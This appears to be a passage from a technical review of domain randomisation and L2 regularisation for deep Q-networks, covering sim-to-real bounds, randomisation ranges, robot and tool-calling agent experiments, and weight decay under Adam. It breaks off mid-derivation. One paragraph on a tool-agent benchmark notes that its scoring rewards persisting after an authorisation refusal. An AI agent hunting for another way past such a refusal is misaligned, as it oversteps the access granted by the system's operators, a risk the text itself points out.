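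$$\bar Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}\bar Q(s',a'),\qquad \bar p(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{\xi}w(\xi\mid s,a)\,p_{\xi}(s'\mid s,a).$$

This is the Bellman equation for a single environment with averaged dynamics. If rewards differ between settings, the equation averages them with the same weights. The DQN learns to act optimally in that averaged environment, which may not be one it trained in.

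With a random slip probability $u$, the averaged environment has a simple form. If $T$ is the kernel without slips and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, then

$$p_u(s'\mid s,a)=(1-u)\,T(s'\mid s,a)+\frac{u}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b}T(s'\mid s,b).$$

Because this formula is linear in $u$, redrawing the slip probability at every step has the same effect as fixing it at its mean. With one draw per episode, the DQN would also have the same fixed point as it does with the mean slip probability if the agent visited every state equally often at every value of $u$.

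In practice, how often the agent visits a cell varies slightly with the slip probability $u$. Suppose $u$ is uniform between 0% and 20% on the cliff grid. A near-greedy agent reaches cells off its usual route mainly by slipping, so it visits them roughly in proportion to $u$. The average slip probability in the data from those cells is then about $\mathbb E[u^2]/\mathbb E[u]$, or 13%, instead of 10%. For an agent that takes the edge path, the average at the start cell is about 11%, because the agent falls and starts again more often in slippery episodes. Random exploration brings all these averages closer to 10%, because it takes the agent off its route at every slip probability.

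The DQN will therefore learn the detour from slip rates of 0–20%, as it would from a fixed 10%. With a range of 0–1%, the average is below the 0.8% above which the detour is better, so the DQN will learn the edge path, even though the detour is better in the most slippery episodes. In both cases the agent learns from the slips in the data and gains almost nothing from the variation in how common they are.

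Most physical parameters are not linear in this way. Suppose a push moves a light box two cells, a medium box one cell and a heavy box not at all. Training on equal numbers of light and heavy boxes gives averaged dynamics in which each push has a 50% chance of moving the box two cells, which does not match a box of any single mass. The DQN also treats each push as an independent chance event, although every push in an episode has the same result as the first.

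This mistake can lose a lot of reward. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 at every pull and the other gives nothing, and the rewarding lever is equally likely to be the left or the right one in each episode. A DQN learns that each lever gives ½ on average, and breaks the tie arbitrarily. In an episode of 100 pulls, it gets a total reward of either 100 or 0. A policy with memory can switch levers after a pull that gives no reward, so it gets at least 99.

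### Bounds for a policy with memory

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, give a theoretical account of this advantage. They model the simulator as a set of $M$ environments that share their states, actions and rewards but have different transition kernels. The real environment is one of the set, but the agent does not know which. Each training episode takes place in an environment drawn uniformly from the set. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies that can use the full history of the episode.

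They bound the *sim-to-real gap*, which is how far the policy's return in the real environment falls below the best possible return there. This gap equals the expected rational value risk, with no training loss subtracted.

The bounds require that in every environment, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. An agent can then experiment and recover from its mistakes. Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition the gap can be of the order of the horizon $H$, which is as bad as possible. The bounds therefore don't cover a robot that can learn how slippery the floor is only through a fall it can't recover from.

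The proof starts from a hand-built policy that loses at most $C$ in every environment in the set. The randomised policy has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its total loss over the $M$ environments is at most $MC$. Losses cannot be negative, so in the worst case all of this loss falls on the real environment, and the gap is at most $MC$.

It remains to find a good hand-built policy. If any two environments differ clearly in at least one state-action pair, the policy can visit such pairs, rule out candidates until one is left, and then act optimally. Its loss depends mainly on how long the identification takes, and the resulting bound on the gap grows only with the cube of $\log H$. If some environments are nearly identical, the agent may never identify the right one. Chen and colleagues then use a learning algorithm that explores efficiently while it earns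 reward, and obtain a gap of order

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}.$$

This grows more slowly than the episode length, so the loss per step tends to zero in long episodes. Chen and colleagues also prove that for any policy, even one with memory, there are sets of environments where the gap is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$. Growth with the square root of $H$ is therefore unavoidable in general, but the dependence on $M$ might be improved.

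These results describe growth rates and are of little use unless episodes are very long. With ten environments, $D=10$ and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound drops below the trivial limit $H$ only when an episode lasts more than about 1.7 million steps.

A continuous range contains infinitely many environments, and the chance of drawing the real one exactly is zero. For this case, Chen and colleagues assume that the policy's return changes smoothly with the parameters near their real values. The factor $M$ is then replaced by $1/\nu$, where $\nu$ is the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one. If "close" means within one percentage point of a true slip probability of 13%, a uniform range of 0–20% gives $\nu=10\%$, and a range of 0–100% gives 2%, which makes this part of the bound five times as large. Randomising more parameters reduces $\nu$ even further. If nine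 independent parameters each have a 10% chance of being close, only one draw in a billion is close in all of them.

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) points out that known bounds of this type require a finite number of actions, which rules out most robot controllers. A DQN meets that requirement but has no memory. Chen and colleagues state that without memory, a policy's worst-case loss grows at least as fast as $H$, as the lever example illustrates.

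### Fitting the distribution to real data

Uniform randomisation ignores anything the developers already know about the real system. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, study a method that starts from a fixed set of recorded transitions from the real system. It fits a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters, choosing the mean and covariance that make the recorded transitions most likely:

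$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[p_{\xi}(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\big].$$

The agent then trains in environments drawn from the fitted distribution. *DROPO* (2022) had already used this approach on real robots, with data that included human demonstrations.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that as the number of transitions $N$ grows, the mean converges to the true parameters and the covariance to zero. The convergence is in probability under their basic assumptions, and almost sure if the log-likelihood also changes smoothly with the mean and covariance. The method therefore randomises only while the parameters are uncertain, and with unlimited data it trains in the one correct simulator.

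Fitting the distribution to recorded transitions relies mainly on two assumptions. The true parameters must be among those the simulator can represent, and no mixture of other parameter values may produce the same averaged dynamics. The slip probability violates the second assumption, because any two distributions with the same mean slip probability produce the same averaged dynamics and so explain the recorded transitions equally well. The fit can therefore find the mean but not the spread. This does not harm a DQN without memory, which learns only the averaged dynamics, but a policy with memory may train on a needlessly wide mixture.

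The improvement on Chen and colleagues' bounds comes from changing one step of the proof. If the fitted distribution gives the real environment a probability of at least $\alpha$, the gap is at most $C/\alpha$. Uniform randomisation is the special case $\alpha=1/M$, which gives the bound $MC$ again. With enough data, $\alpha$ no longer depends on $M$, so the bounds lose a factor of $M$. The table leaves out $D$ and other quantities that are the same in both columns.

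| Set of $M$ environments | Uniform draws | Draws fitted to data |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different from one another | $M^3\log(MH)$ | $M^2\log(MH)$ |
| Possibly nearly identical | $\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$ | $\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$ |

Fickinger and colleagues refined an earlier bound to get the uniform bound in the first row, replacing the cube of the logarithm with the logarithm. In the earlier example with ten possibly similar environments, putting half the probability on the real one reduces the episode length at which the bound becomes informative from 1.7 million steps to about 53,000.

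For continuous parameters, Fickinger and colleagues conclude that the fitted method has a strictly smaller gap than uniform randomisation. This does not follow, because they compare only upper bounds on the two gaps, and the method with the looser bound can still have the smaller gap.

Another of their results is more relevant to a DQN without memory, because it concerns the averaged environment directly. The gap in deployment is at most the policy's gap in the averaged environment plus a term proportional to $H^2$ times the distance between the averaged kernel and the real one. If the simulator cannot reproduce the real dynamics at any setting, that term stays above zero however much data the developers collect.

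The accompanying experiment is weak evidence. With limited data, the fitted distribution can become too narrow while its mean is still wrong, so Fickinger and colleagues added a bonus for spread to DROPO. They tested DROPO with and without the bonus on a simulated robot arm with four unknown masses. The bonus reduced the distance between estimated and true masses from 6.19 kg to 1.44 kg with 20 recorded trajectories, and from 3.35 kg to 2.28 kg with 40. But each true mass was exactly in the middle of its search range, so guessing the midpoints would have given no error. They also reported results only for the estimated masses, not for how well a policy trained on them performs.

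### Choosing and adapting the range

Many developers still set the ranges by hand. Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a few parameters that matter for the task, since the computation needed to average over environments grows exponentially with the number of parameters. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* advises first measuring the important parameters as accurately as is practical, then randomising over the remaining uncertainty. It also warns that implausible combinations of parameters can lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour.

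Drawing each parameter independently can easily produce physically impossible combinations. For example, static friction must not be lower than dynamic friction, because an object at rest resists sliding at least as much as one already moving. The default procedure in the robot simulator Isaac Lab draws the two separately and, if dynamic friction is higher, lowers it to match static friction. When both have the same uniform range, this makes the two values equal in half of all draws. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) avoids this by drawing dynamic friction first and then drawing static friction from the values above it.

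Automatic widening starts with a narrow range and expands it as the agent improves. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube. As Muratore and colleagues describe it, the algorithm widened the limits of each parameter separately until the return fell by more than a set amount. The method needs only simulated scores, and the agent trains in easy environments before hard ones. But the range depends on what the agent can handle, which may have little to do with the conditions in deployment. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that even a range that contains the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value.

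Active selection keeps the same range of environments but more often samples the ones from which the agent has most to learn. Adversarial methods go further by searching for the disturbances that most reduce the agent's performance.

If the developers can run trials in the target environment, they can also tune the distribution to maximise the return there. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) do this with two nested searches in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*. The outer search uses the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly samples candidates and moves towards the best of them.

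1. Propose several candidate distributions, each with a mean and a variance for every simulator parameter.
2. For each candidate, train a policy in environments drawn from it.
3. Run each trained policy in the target environment and record its return.
4. Shift the search towards the candidates with the highest returns, and repeat.

Vuong and colleagues used one physics simulator for training and a second as a stand-in for reality. The randomised parameters were the masses and damping of a simulated robot's parts and the strength of gravity, nine for a one-legged hopper and 15 for a two-legged walker. Over five runs, the tuned distributions of these parameters increased the return in the second simulator by an average of 102% for the hopper and 80% for the walker, with minimum gains of 28% and 19%.

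The baseline was an untuned default distribution, which centred every parameter on the training simulator's value and gave each a variance of 1, regardless of its units or typical size. The gains show that the choice of distribution matters a great deal, but not that the search beats an expert's choice. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate distribution requires training a new policy. It also uses trials in the deployment environment, which developers often use domain randomisation to avoid.

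## How wide to randomise, and what happens outside the range

A wider randomisation range is more likely to include the conditions an agent will meet in deployment, but it gives the agent less practice in each part of the range. Experiments on simulated bodies, robots and language agents suggest that covering the deployment conditions does not guarantee good results, and that agents sometimes cope with conditions they never trained on.

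### Five ranges on 18 control tasks

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared five levels of randomisation for three learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, using only fresh data. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old transitions from a replay buffer, as a DQN does, but can output continuous actions such as motor forces. TD-MPC2 learns a model of the dynamics and uses it to plan.

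The 18 tasks involve simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker, a pole on a cart and a finger that spins an object. At one level of training, the agent trained only in the nominal environment, where the physical parameters have their default values. At the other four, the simulator multiplied each of five physical parameters by a factor drawn uniformly from a range. The table gives each range as a change from the default value.

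| Parameter | Narrow | Moderate | Broad | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | ±15% | ±20% | ±30% | −50% to +80% |
| Joint damping | −30% to +50% | −40% to +70% | −50% to +100% | −70% to +200% |
| Motor strength | ±15% | ±20% | ±30% | −50% to +60% |
| Friction | ±30% | ±40% | ±50% | −70% to +100% |
| Link length | ±5% | ±10% | ±15% | ±20% |

The zero-shot tests used two fixed sets of 15 environments, and every policy ran for 10 episodes in each environment. The near-nominal set used parameters from the narrow ranges. The shifted set used values outside the narrow ranges but inside the broad and extensive ones, such as a mass 25% below or above nominal, so its conditions were new to agents trained on the narrow ranges.

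In the near-nominal tests, narrow randomisation often scored better than no randomisation, but widening the range could reduce the gain. The broad and extensive ranges covered every test condition, but they did not consistently beat the narrow and moderate ranges in the shifted tests. On the finger-spinning task, narrow randomisation gave strong results for all three algorithms in conditions outside its range.

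The effect also depended on the task and the algorithm. Randomisation substantially improved SAC on two of the walker tasks, but broader ranges lowered scores for several other combinations of algorithm and task. No algorithm benefited consistently more than the others. SAC is the closest of the three to a DQN, and its results don't suggest that randomisation is incompatible with learning from a replay buffer.

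Hamed and colleagues trained six copies of each agent with different random seeds, but tested only the best copy on transfer. This could hide a drawback of wide ranges, because the best of six might still look good even if a wide range made most training runs fail. Testing one policy per setting also makes it hard to separate the effect of the range from luck. No test went beyond the broad ranges, so the experiment cannot show how policies trained on the broad or extensive ranges cope with conditions outside them.

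### How quickly practice thins out

Each parameter's broad range is at most three times as wide as its narrow one, but the differences in width multiply across five parameters. If the simulator draws the parameters independently, all five fall within their narrow, near-nominal ranges in 15% of moderate training environments, 2.7% of broad ones and 0.16% (about one in 600) of extensive ones.

The broad and extensive training ranges cover the shifted tests, but all five parameters take shifted values in only 3.1% of broad environments and 0.19% of extensive ones. The agent therefore has to rely mostly on what it learned in other conditions, which may be why coverage made so little difference. Hamed and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that broader randomisation makes the learning problem harder and leaves less experience in any particular region.

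The moderate ranges cover even less of the shifted set than comparing parameters one at a time suggests. Each range overlaps the shifted values for its parameter, but only about 1.2% of shifted environments have all five parameters inside the moderate ranges, so probably none of the 15 test environments do.

More training can make up for some of this lost practice. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer simulated steps than PPO, but PPO often produced a good policy in less time because it ran 2,048 simulations in parallel, while the others used their standard single-environment setups. Developers with a fast simulator may therefore be able to use a wider range.

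### Why a wide range makes a policy cautious

Even with unlimited training, a wide range can lower performance in the nominal environment. Suppose a robot must choose a walking speed without knowing the floor's grip. In suitable units, it falls and earns zero reward if its speed exceeds the grip. Otherwise, its reward is its speed. If the nominal grip is 1, a robot that knew the grip would walk at speed 1.

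Now suppose that training draws the grip uniformly between $1-w$ and $1+w$. At a speed $v$ within this range, the expected reward is

$$v\cdot\frac{1+w-v}{2w},$$

where the fraction is the chance of staying upright. The best speed is $1-w$ or $(1+w)/2$, whichever is higher. For grip between 0.9 and 1.1, the robot should walk at 0.9, and for grip between 0.7 and 1.3, it should walk at 0.7. The average grip has not changed, but the robot is now 30% slower than necessary on the nominal floor. It slows down because walking slightly too slowly costs little, while walking slightly too fast costs the whole reward.

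An even wider range does not always make the robot more cautious. For grip between 0.5 and 1.5, the best speed is 0.75, and the robot falls in a quarter of its training environments. Avoiding those falls would slow the robot too much on the other floors. If each fall carries a penalty of 1, the best speed drops to 0.5 and the robot never falls. The width of the range and the penalty for failure therefore need to be chosen together.

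In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) compared three ranges for a 180 cm humanoid robot weighing about 100 kg. They measured the root-mean-square error between the robot's forward speed and the commanded speed.

| Range | Link mass | Motor constant | Maximum delay | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ±20% | ±10% | 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
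| Intermediate | ±40% | ±20% | 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | ±60% | ±30% | 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

Cha and colleagues attribute the drop in performance at very wide ranges to conservative behaviour. The policy had a recurrent memory, so if they are right, being able to adapt during an episode did not remove the need for caution. But speed error alone could mean that the robot walks too slowly or that it walks unsteadily. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed with the range.

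These figures appear to come from simulation, because the intermediate one matches the result reported for a test in the nominal environment of MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The policies were trained in a different simulator, Isaac Gym. Changing simulators is itself an environment shift, which may be why the narrow range did worst even with nominal parameters.

Some caution can be desirable on a real robot. The robot in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* had to ride up a ramp, jump a gap and land on a staircase. If it approached too slowly, its rear wheel hit the front edge of the stairs. Hitting the edge worked in simulation, but on the real robot it burst tyres and broke rims and carbon frames. The developers spent several months adjusting the randomisation and the track to get a policy conservative enough to avoid such failures but aggressive enough to finish the course.

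### Ranges in the wrong place

A range of sensible width can still cause harm if it is centred on the wrong values. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, describe three examples for the four-legged robot ANYmal-D:

- If the simulated robot is too heavy, the policy learns to hold the body too high, and the real robot can tip over.
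- If the simulated robot is too light, the policy learns to crouch, which increases the risk of foot collisions, high joint torques and wear.
- If the simulated floor has too much friction, the policy learns to rely on grip that the real floor lacks, and the robot slips and falls.

They illustrate these failures with pictures but do not report how often each occurs. They also note that the problem does not show up in the simulated score, because the robot walks well under the incorrect dynamics.

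Simulated scores had a similar limitation in the bicycle study. Policies trained with and without randomisation performed about equally well in simulation, so their scores gave no indication of whether randomisation would help on the real robot. On the ramp-and-staircase course, the policy succeeded in 99% of simulated runs but only eight of ten real ones. With so few real runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

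Danesh and colleagues propose a way to choose the range without first testing the new policy on the real robot:

1. Record data from the real robot while it runs an existing, safe policy.
2. Train a new policy in a narrow range, together with several *critics*, which are networks that estimate the value of actions. An extra term in the loss encourages the critics to disagree about conditions just outside the range.
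3. Run the critics on the recorded data. If they disagree by more than a threshold, widen the range and continue training.
4. Deploy the policy once the disagreement falls below the threshold.

For ANYmal-D, the method first varied the body's mass by up to 1 kg in either direction. The critics' disagreement on data from ten runs of the real robot exceeded the threshold, so the method widened the range to 3 kg. The disagreement then fell below the threshold, and training stopped short of the simulator's default range of 5 kg. The robot completed all of its 60-second trials carrying a 3 kg load over concrete, carpet and coated stone.

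This shows that the chosen range was adequate, but not that the method chose better than a simpler rule would have. The hardware test did not include the rejected 1 kg policy or one trained on the default 5 kg range. The 3 kg load was also at the edge of the training range, not outside it. The method needs recordings that represent the deployment conditions, so it could miss a hazard that is absent from the recordings.

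### Differences that no parameter describes

The real world can fall outside the training range because a parameter has a value the agent never met in training, such as a heavier load. It can also differ from the simulator in a way that none of the simulator's parameters can represent, and then widening the ranges may not help.

Cha and colleagues make this point using the equation of motion for a robot. They show that changing the simulator's parameters to $\xi$ has the same effect as keeping the nominal parameters and adding an extra torque $\tau_\xi(s)$ at the joints:

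$$\tau_{\text{inertia}}+\tau_{\text{velocity}}+\tau_{\text{gravity}}+\tau_{\text{contact}}=\tau_{\text{motor}}+\tau_\xi(s).$$

Here $s$ is the robot's state, and the simulator computes every term on the left with the nominal parameters. Randomising $\xi$ therefore randomises the extra torque, but the simulator's equations limit the forms that torque can take. If the simulator has no model of springy joints, for example, no choice of mass or friction will reproduce their effect exactly.

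They instead generate the extra torque with a small neural network that takes the robot's state as input. They draw the network's weights at random at the start of each episode and never train it, so the robot experiences a different pattern of disturbances each time. The disturbances can reach 50 newton-metres at each joint, but half of the simulated robots train without any, so that they learn a normal gait. Apart from a random delay, this method leaves the simulator's parameters at their nominal values.

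The table compares the two methods in simulation. The first two rows give the share of 2,048 robots that completed a 20-second walk. The remaining rows give the average speed when the command was 0.8 m/s.

| Test | Randomised parameters | Random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the parameter ranges | 94.1% | 99.7% |
| Wider parameter ranges | 89.5% | 98.4% |
| Nominal joints | 0.42 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
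| Extreme joint damping and friction | 0.17 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Springy joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

When the test ranges widened, the number of failures under parameter randomisation rose from 120 to 216. Cha and colleagues describe these ranges as 10% wider than those in training, but two controller settings varied far more, between 0.45 and 1.55 times their nominal values. Even in the wide range of their earlier comparison, these settings varied only from 0.85 to 1.15. The increase in failures therefore does not show that exceeding the training range by 10% is enough to cause serious trouble.

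The nominal speed of 0.42 m/s is also hard to reconcile with the intermediate range's speed error of 0.201 m/s. An average shortfall of 0.38 m/s implies an average error at least that large, so the two tests cannot have measured the same thing.

On the real robot, both methods performed about equally well on an ordinary laboratory floor. Cha and colleagues then fitted feet that were each 3 kg heavier, added batteries to the body and had the robot walk on a soft gym mat. All the policies trained with randomised parameters fell, while all those trained with random networks kept walking. The comparison covered only three training runs per method, but the contrast is striking because the successful policies had never trained with a changed mass.

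The bicycle robot also encountered conditions its simulator did not represent. The developers varied the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.2 during training, but the wheels still slipped on dry gravel in 20 of the 67 trail runs they analysed, possibly because a friction coefficient does not describe loose stones moving under a wheel. In another 14 runs, the robot hit roots, thin trunks or other obstacles too small to appear on its height map, a problem that a wider friction range would not have fixed.

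### Language agents that call tools

*AgentRobustBench* separates coverage from transfer more clearly, because one kind of disturbance was missing from training altogether. Its agents are language models that answer a request by calling a software tool, such as a weather service. The benchmark starts with 199 unmodified tasks and applies 22 types of disturbance to them, which gives 3,522 disturbed versions. The disturbances fall into four groups:

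- **Observation (4 types):** the request contains typing errors, or the request or tool documentation has different wording.
- **Action (6 types):** the list of tools includes a distractor with the same name as the right tool or a similar function.
- **Reward (6 types):** names or descriptions give a misleading impression of a tool's cost or speed.
- **Transition (6 types):** the first tool call returns an error, such as a timeout.

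The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 3,905 disturbed tasks from the first three groups. They left out transition errors because a fixed set of training examples cannot respond to the model's calls. They compared this model with a public one trained from the same starting point by the same method, but on undisturbed tasks. The drops below are in percentage points from each model's accuracy on undisturbed tasks, and the ± figures give 95% intervals.

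| Measure | Undisturbed training | Disturbed training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undisturbed tasks | 63.8 ± 6.5% | 64.3 ± 6.5% |
| Accuracy on disturbed tasks | 40.4 ± 1.6% | 46.3 ± 1.6% |
| Drop from observation changes | 2.0 ± 7.5 | 0.9 ± 7.5 |
| Drop from distractor tools | 14.3 ± 7.5 | 14.7 ± 7.4 |
| Drop from misleading tool information | 45.0 ± 7.3 | 33.1 ± 7.6 |
| Drop from runtime errors | 31.5 ± 7.1 | 23.1 ± 7.1 |

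Training with disturbances closed about 26% of the gap from misleading tool information and 27% of the gap from runtime errors, even though runtime errors were not among the training disturbances. Both improvements were statistically significant, and accuracy on undisturbed tasks did not fall. Including a disturbance in training was also not enough to guarantee improvement here, since training included distractor tools but made no difference to the gap they caused.

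The paper suggests that the model was too small to learn to tell same-name tools apart. Results for one family of larger models fit this explanation, as the drop from distractors shrank from 15.6 points with 8 billion parameters to 9.0 with 14 billion and disappeared with 32 billion.

For runtime errors, the proposed explanation is that disturbed training made the model more persistent. The paper divides the failures into wrong calls, where the model called a tool incorrectly after the error, and omitted calls, where it gave up. Out of 1,194 tests, omitted calls fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. The model therefore retried more often, and many of the extra attempts succeeded.

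Roughly half of this improvement over undisturbed training exists because undisturbed training made the original model worse. Before any of this reinforcement learning, the original model solved about 37% of the tasks with runtime errors. Undisturbed training reduced this to 32%, while disturbed training raised it to 41%.

The scoring also favours persistence. Every test in this group begins with an error, and the model gets full credit if it then calls the right tool correctly. This is sensible after a timeout, but one of the six simulated errors is an authorisation refusal. In a real system, repeating a refused call would often be useless, and looking for another way in could be harmful.

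A separate experiment tested whether training on other disturbances helps a model handle misleading tool information. The model trained on undisturbed tasks solved 18.8% of the tests. Training on only observation changes and distractors raised this to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that also included misleading tool information raised it to 30.3%, so training without such information gave a little over a third of the gain.

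The intervals in *AgentRobustBench* account for the limited number of test items but not for variation between training runs. The interval for overall accuracy on disturbed tasks is also too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 3,522 versions were independent, when they come from only 199 tasks.

### A small test on deep Q-networks

*Evaluating the robustness of DQN and QR-DQN under domain randomization* (Zwetsloot, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested DQN and QR-DQN, which the robot and language-agent studies did not use, in simulated highway driving. QR-DQN is a variant of DQN that estimates the distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. The agents earned rewards for driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and were penalised for crashing.

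The default simulator has seven vehicles per lane. Zwetsloot trained some agents at this density, others at densities drawn from six to nine, and others at eight or nine, then tested all of them at densities from five to ten. The table gives the average number of crashes in ten test drives, with the standard error over five training runs.

| Vehicles per lane in training | DQN | QR-DQN |
|---|---|---|
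| 7 | 4.8 ± 1.7 | 3.8 ± 1.1 |
| 6–9 | 3.4 ± 1.4 | 3.4 ± 1.0 |
| 8–9 | 3.0 ± 0.7 | 1.6 ± 0.7 |

The agents trained only in dense traffic crashed least, although four of the six test densities were outside their training range. That range was narrower and more difficult than the six-to-nine range, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of width and difficulty. A memoryless DQN learns to act for the average of the dynamics it trains on, and training only in dense traffic shifts that average towards more dangerous conditions. The DQN trained this way also earned about 3% less reward per step than the one trained at the default density, as might be expected if it drove more cautiously.

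In another experiment, Zwetsloot varied the number of lanes, the number of vehicles, their spacing and how readily they gave way, all at once. Compared with default training, crashes rose from 3.4 to 3.8 for DQN and fell from 2.4 to 2.2 for QR-DQN. Both changes are much smaller than their standard errors, so there is no clear sign that this randomisation helped.

The improvements from randomising traffic density alone are also uncertain, since chance could plausibly explain either one. For DQN, crashes fell from 4.8 to 3.0, which is about one standard error of the difference. For QR-DQN, they fell from 3.8 to 1.6, or about 1.7 standard errors.

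Zwetsloot suggests that QR-DQN crashed less because it takes risk into account. But standard QR-DQN chooses the action with the highest average return, so estimating the distribution of returns does not by itself make it avoid risk. Any real advantage more likely comes from how predicting a distribution changes what the network learns.

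## L2 regularisation of the network's weights

Unlike domain randomisation, which changes the data that a DQN learns from, L2 regularisation only penalises large weights. The best-known experiments provide little evidence on whether this penalty protects an agent from changed dynamics, because they either combined L2 with another method, left the dynamics unchanged or did not test L2.

### The penalty and its gradient step

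Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, add the penalty to the DQN loss:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[(y-Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big]+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

Here $y$ is the target, $\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For one transition, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ is

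$$\theta\leftarrow(1-2\eta\lambda)\,\theta+2\eta\,\big(y-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta).$$

The factor in front of $\theta$ shrinks every weight by the same proportion, and the other term moves the output towards the target as usual.

Suppose the network is a single weight $w$, its output is $w$, and the target is always 100. With $w=50$, learning rate $\eta=0.1$ and penalty coefficient $\lambda=0.01$, a step without the penalty moves $w$ to 60, and a step with it moves $w$ to 59.9. With the penalty, $w$ converges to $100/(1+\lambda)$, or about 99.

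The penalty shrinks weights more if they rarely affect the output. A weight that affects the output in only a fraction $f$ of transitions settles at $100f/(f+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $f=1\%$, it settles at 50, compared with 100 without the penalty. This helps if the weight responds to a rare feature that is an accident of the training data, but it does harm if the feature marks a rare danger.

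### Weight decay under the Adam optimiser

*Weight decay* multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. For plain gradient descent this is the same as an L2 penalty, but *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the two differ under Adam, the optimiser that Qian and colleagues use. Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $\hat v$, of the squared gradient. Its step is

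$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ too. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, weights with highly variable gradients then get less regularisation. A variant called AdamW avoids this by subtracting $\eta\lambda\theta$ separately, outside the division.

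For example, suppose two weights of size 1 have gradients that are typically about 10 and 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a penalty gradient of 0.01, Adam shrinks the first weight by about $10^{-6}$ per step and the second by about $10^{-4}$. AdamW with $\lambda=0.01$ shrinks both by $10^{-5}$ per step.

The difference between an L2 penalty in the loss and AdamW's weight decay matters most for weights that receive no gradient from the data. Suppose each cell of a grid has its own input weights and the agent stops visiting one cell. Adam's running average of that cell's squared gradients shrinks, so Adam divides the penalty by a smaller and smaller number. With Adam's usual settings, a weight whose gradients used to be about 0.1 loses most of its size within roughly 5,000 updates. With AdamW, the same weight takes about 69,000 updates to halve. A penalty in the loss can therefore erase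 what a DQN learned about places it no longer visits.

A value of $\lambda$ chosen for one method may therefore be unsuitable for the other. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) used $5\times10^{-4}$ with Adam and $10^{-2}$ with AdamW to train image classifiers, and found that Adam generalised poorly under strong weight decay while AdamW stayed stable. The strengths that Qian and colleagues tried in Taxi and Cliff Walking, from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$, are likewise specific to their setup.

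### Why smaller weights might help

One argument for L2 is that it makes the value function smoother. In a ReLU network, the distance between two outputs is at most the distance between their inputs multiplied by the norms of all the layers, so small weights limit how much a slight change in the observation can alter the values. But a greedy agent acts on the differences between action values, and by the scaling argument these can shrink too. The agent's choices become more stable only if the penalty smooths the values more than it narrows those differences.

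Smoothness can also be wrong for the task. On the cliff grid, stepping down is disastrous from the last cell along the cliff edge but correct from the next cell, and a very smooth network would produce similar outputs for both cells.

Another argument is that L2 reduces reliance on accidental features. Suppose two cues always appear together in training, but only one will still be present in deployment. Each cue is an input of 1, and the correct output is 10. Any two weights that add to 10 fit the data, but the penalty is lowest when both are 5. If either cue then disappears, the output falls to 5. Without the penalty, the network might have relied entirely on the lasting cue and still output 10, or entirely on the accidental one and output 0. L2 divides the weight equally because nothing in the data shows which cue will last.

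L2 regularisation spreads weight across both cues but gives more to the one with the larger input. If the accidental cue has an input of 3 and the lasting cue an input of 1, the solution with the smallest L2 penalty gives them weights of 3 and 1 respectively. The accidental cue then supplies nine tenths of the value.

Developers can also aim for consistent behaviour directly, whereas L2 could produce it only as a by-product. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested a regulariser meant to make a policy less sensitive to visual changes. In a small grid with two equally good routes, agents trained with this regulariser took the same route in two versions of the scene 100% of the time, compared with 86% for agents trained with randomisation alone.

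### A network that supplies its own targets

In the one-weight example the target was fixed at 100, but a DQN computes its targets from its own estimates. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, with a discount factor of 0.99. The true value is still 100, but the target is now $1+0.99w^-$, where $w^-$ is the target network's copy of the weight. Once the copy has caught up, the weight comes to rest at

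$$w=\frac{1}{1-\gamma+\lambda}.$$

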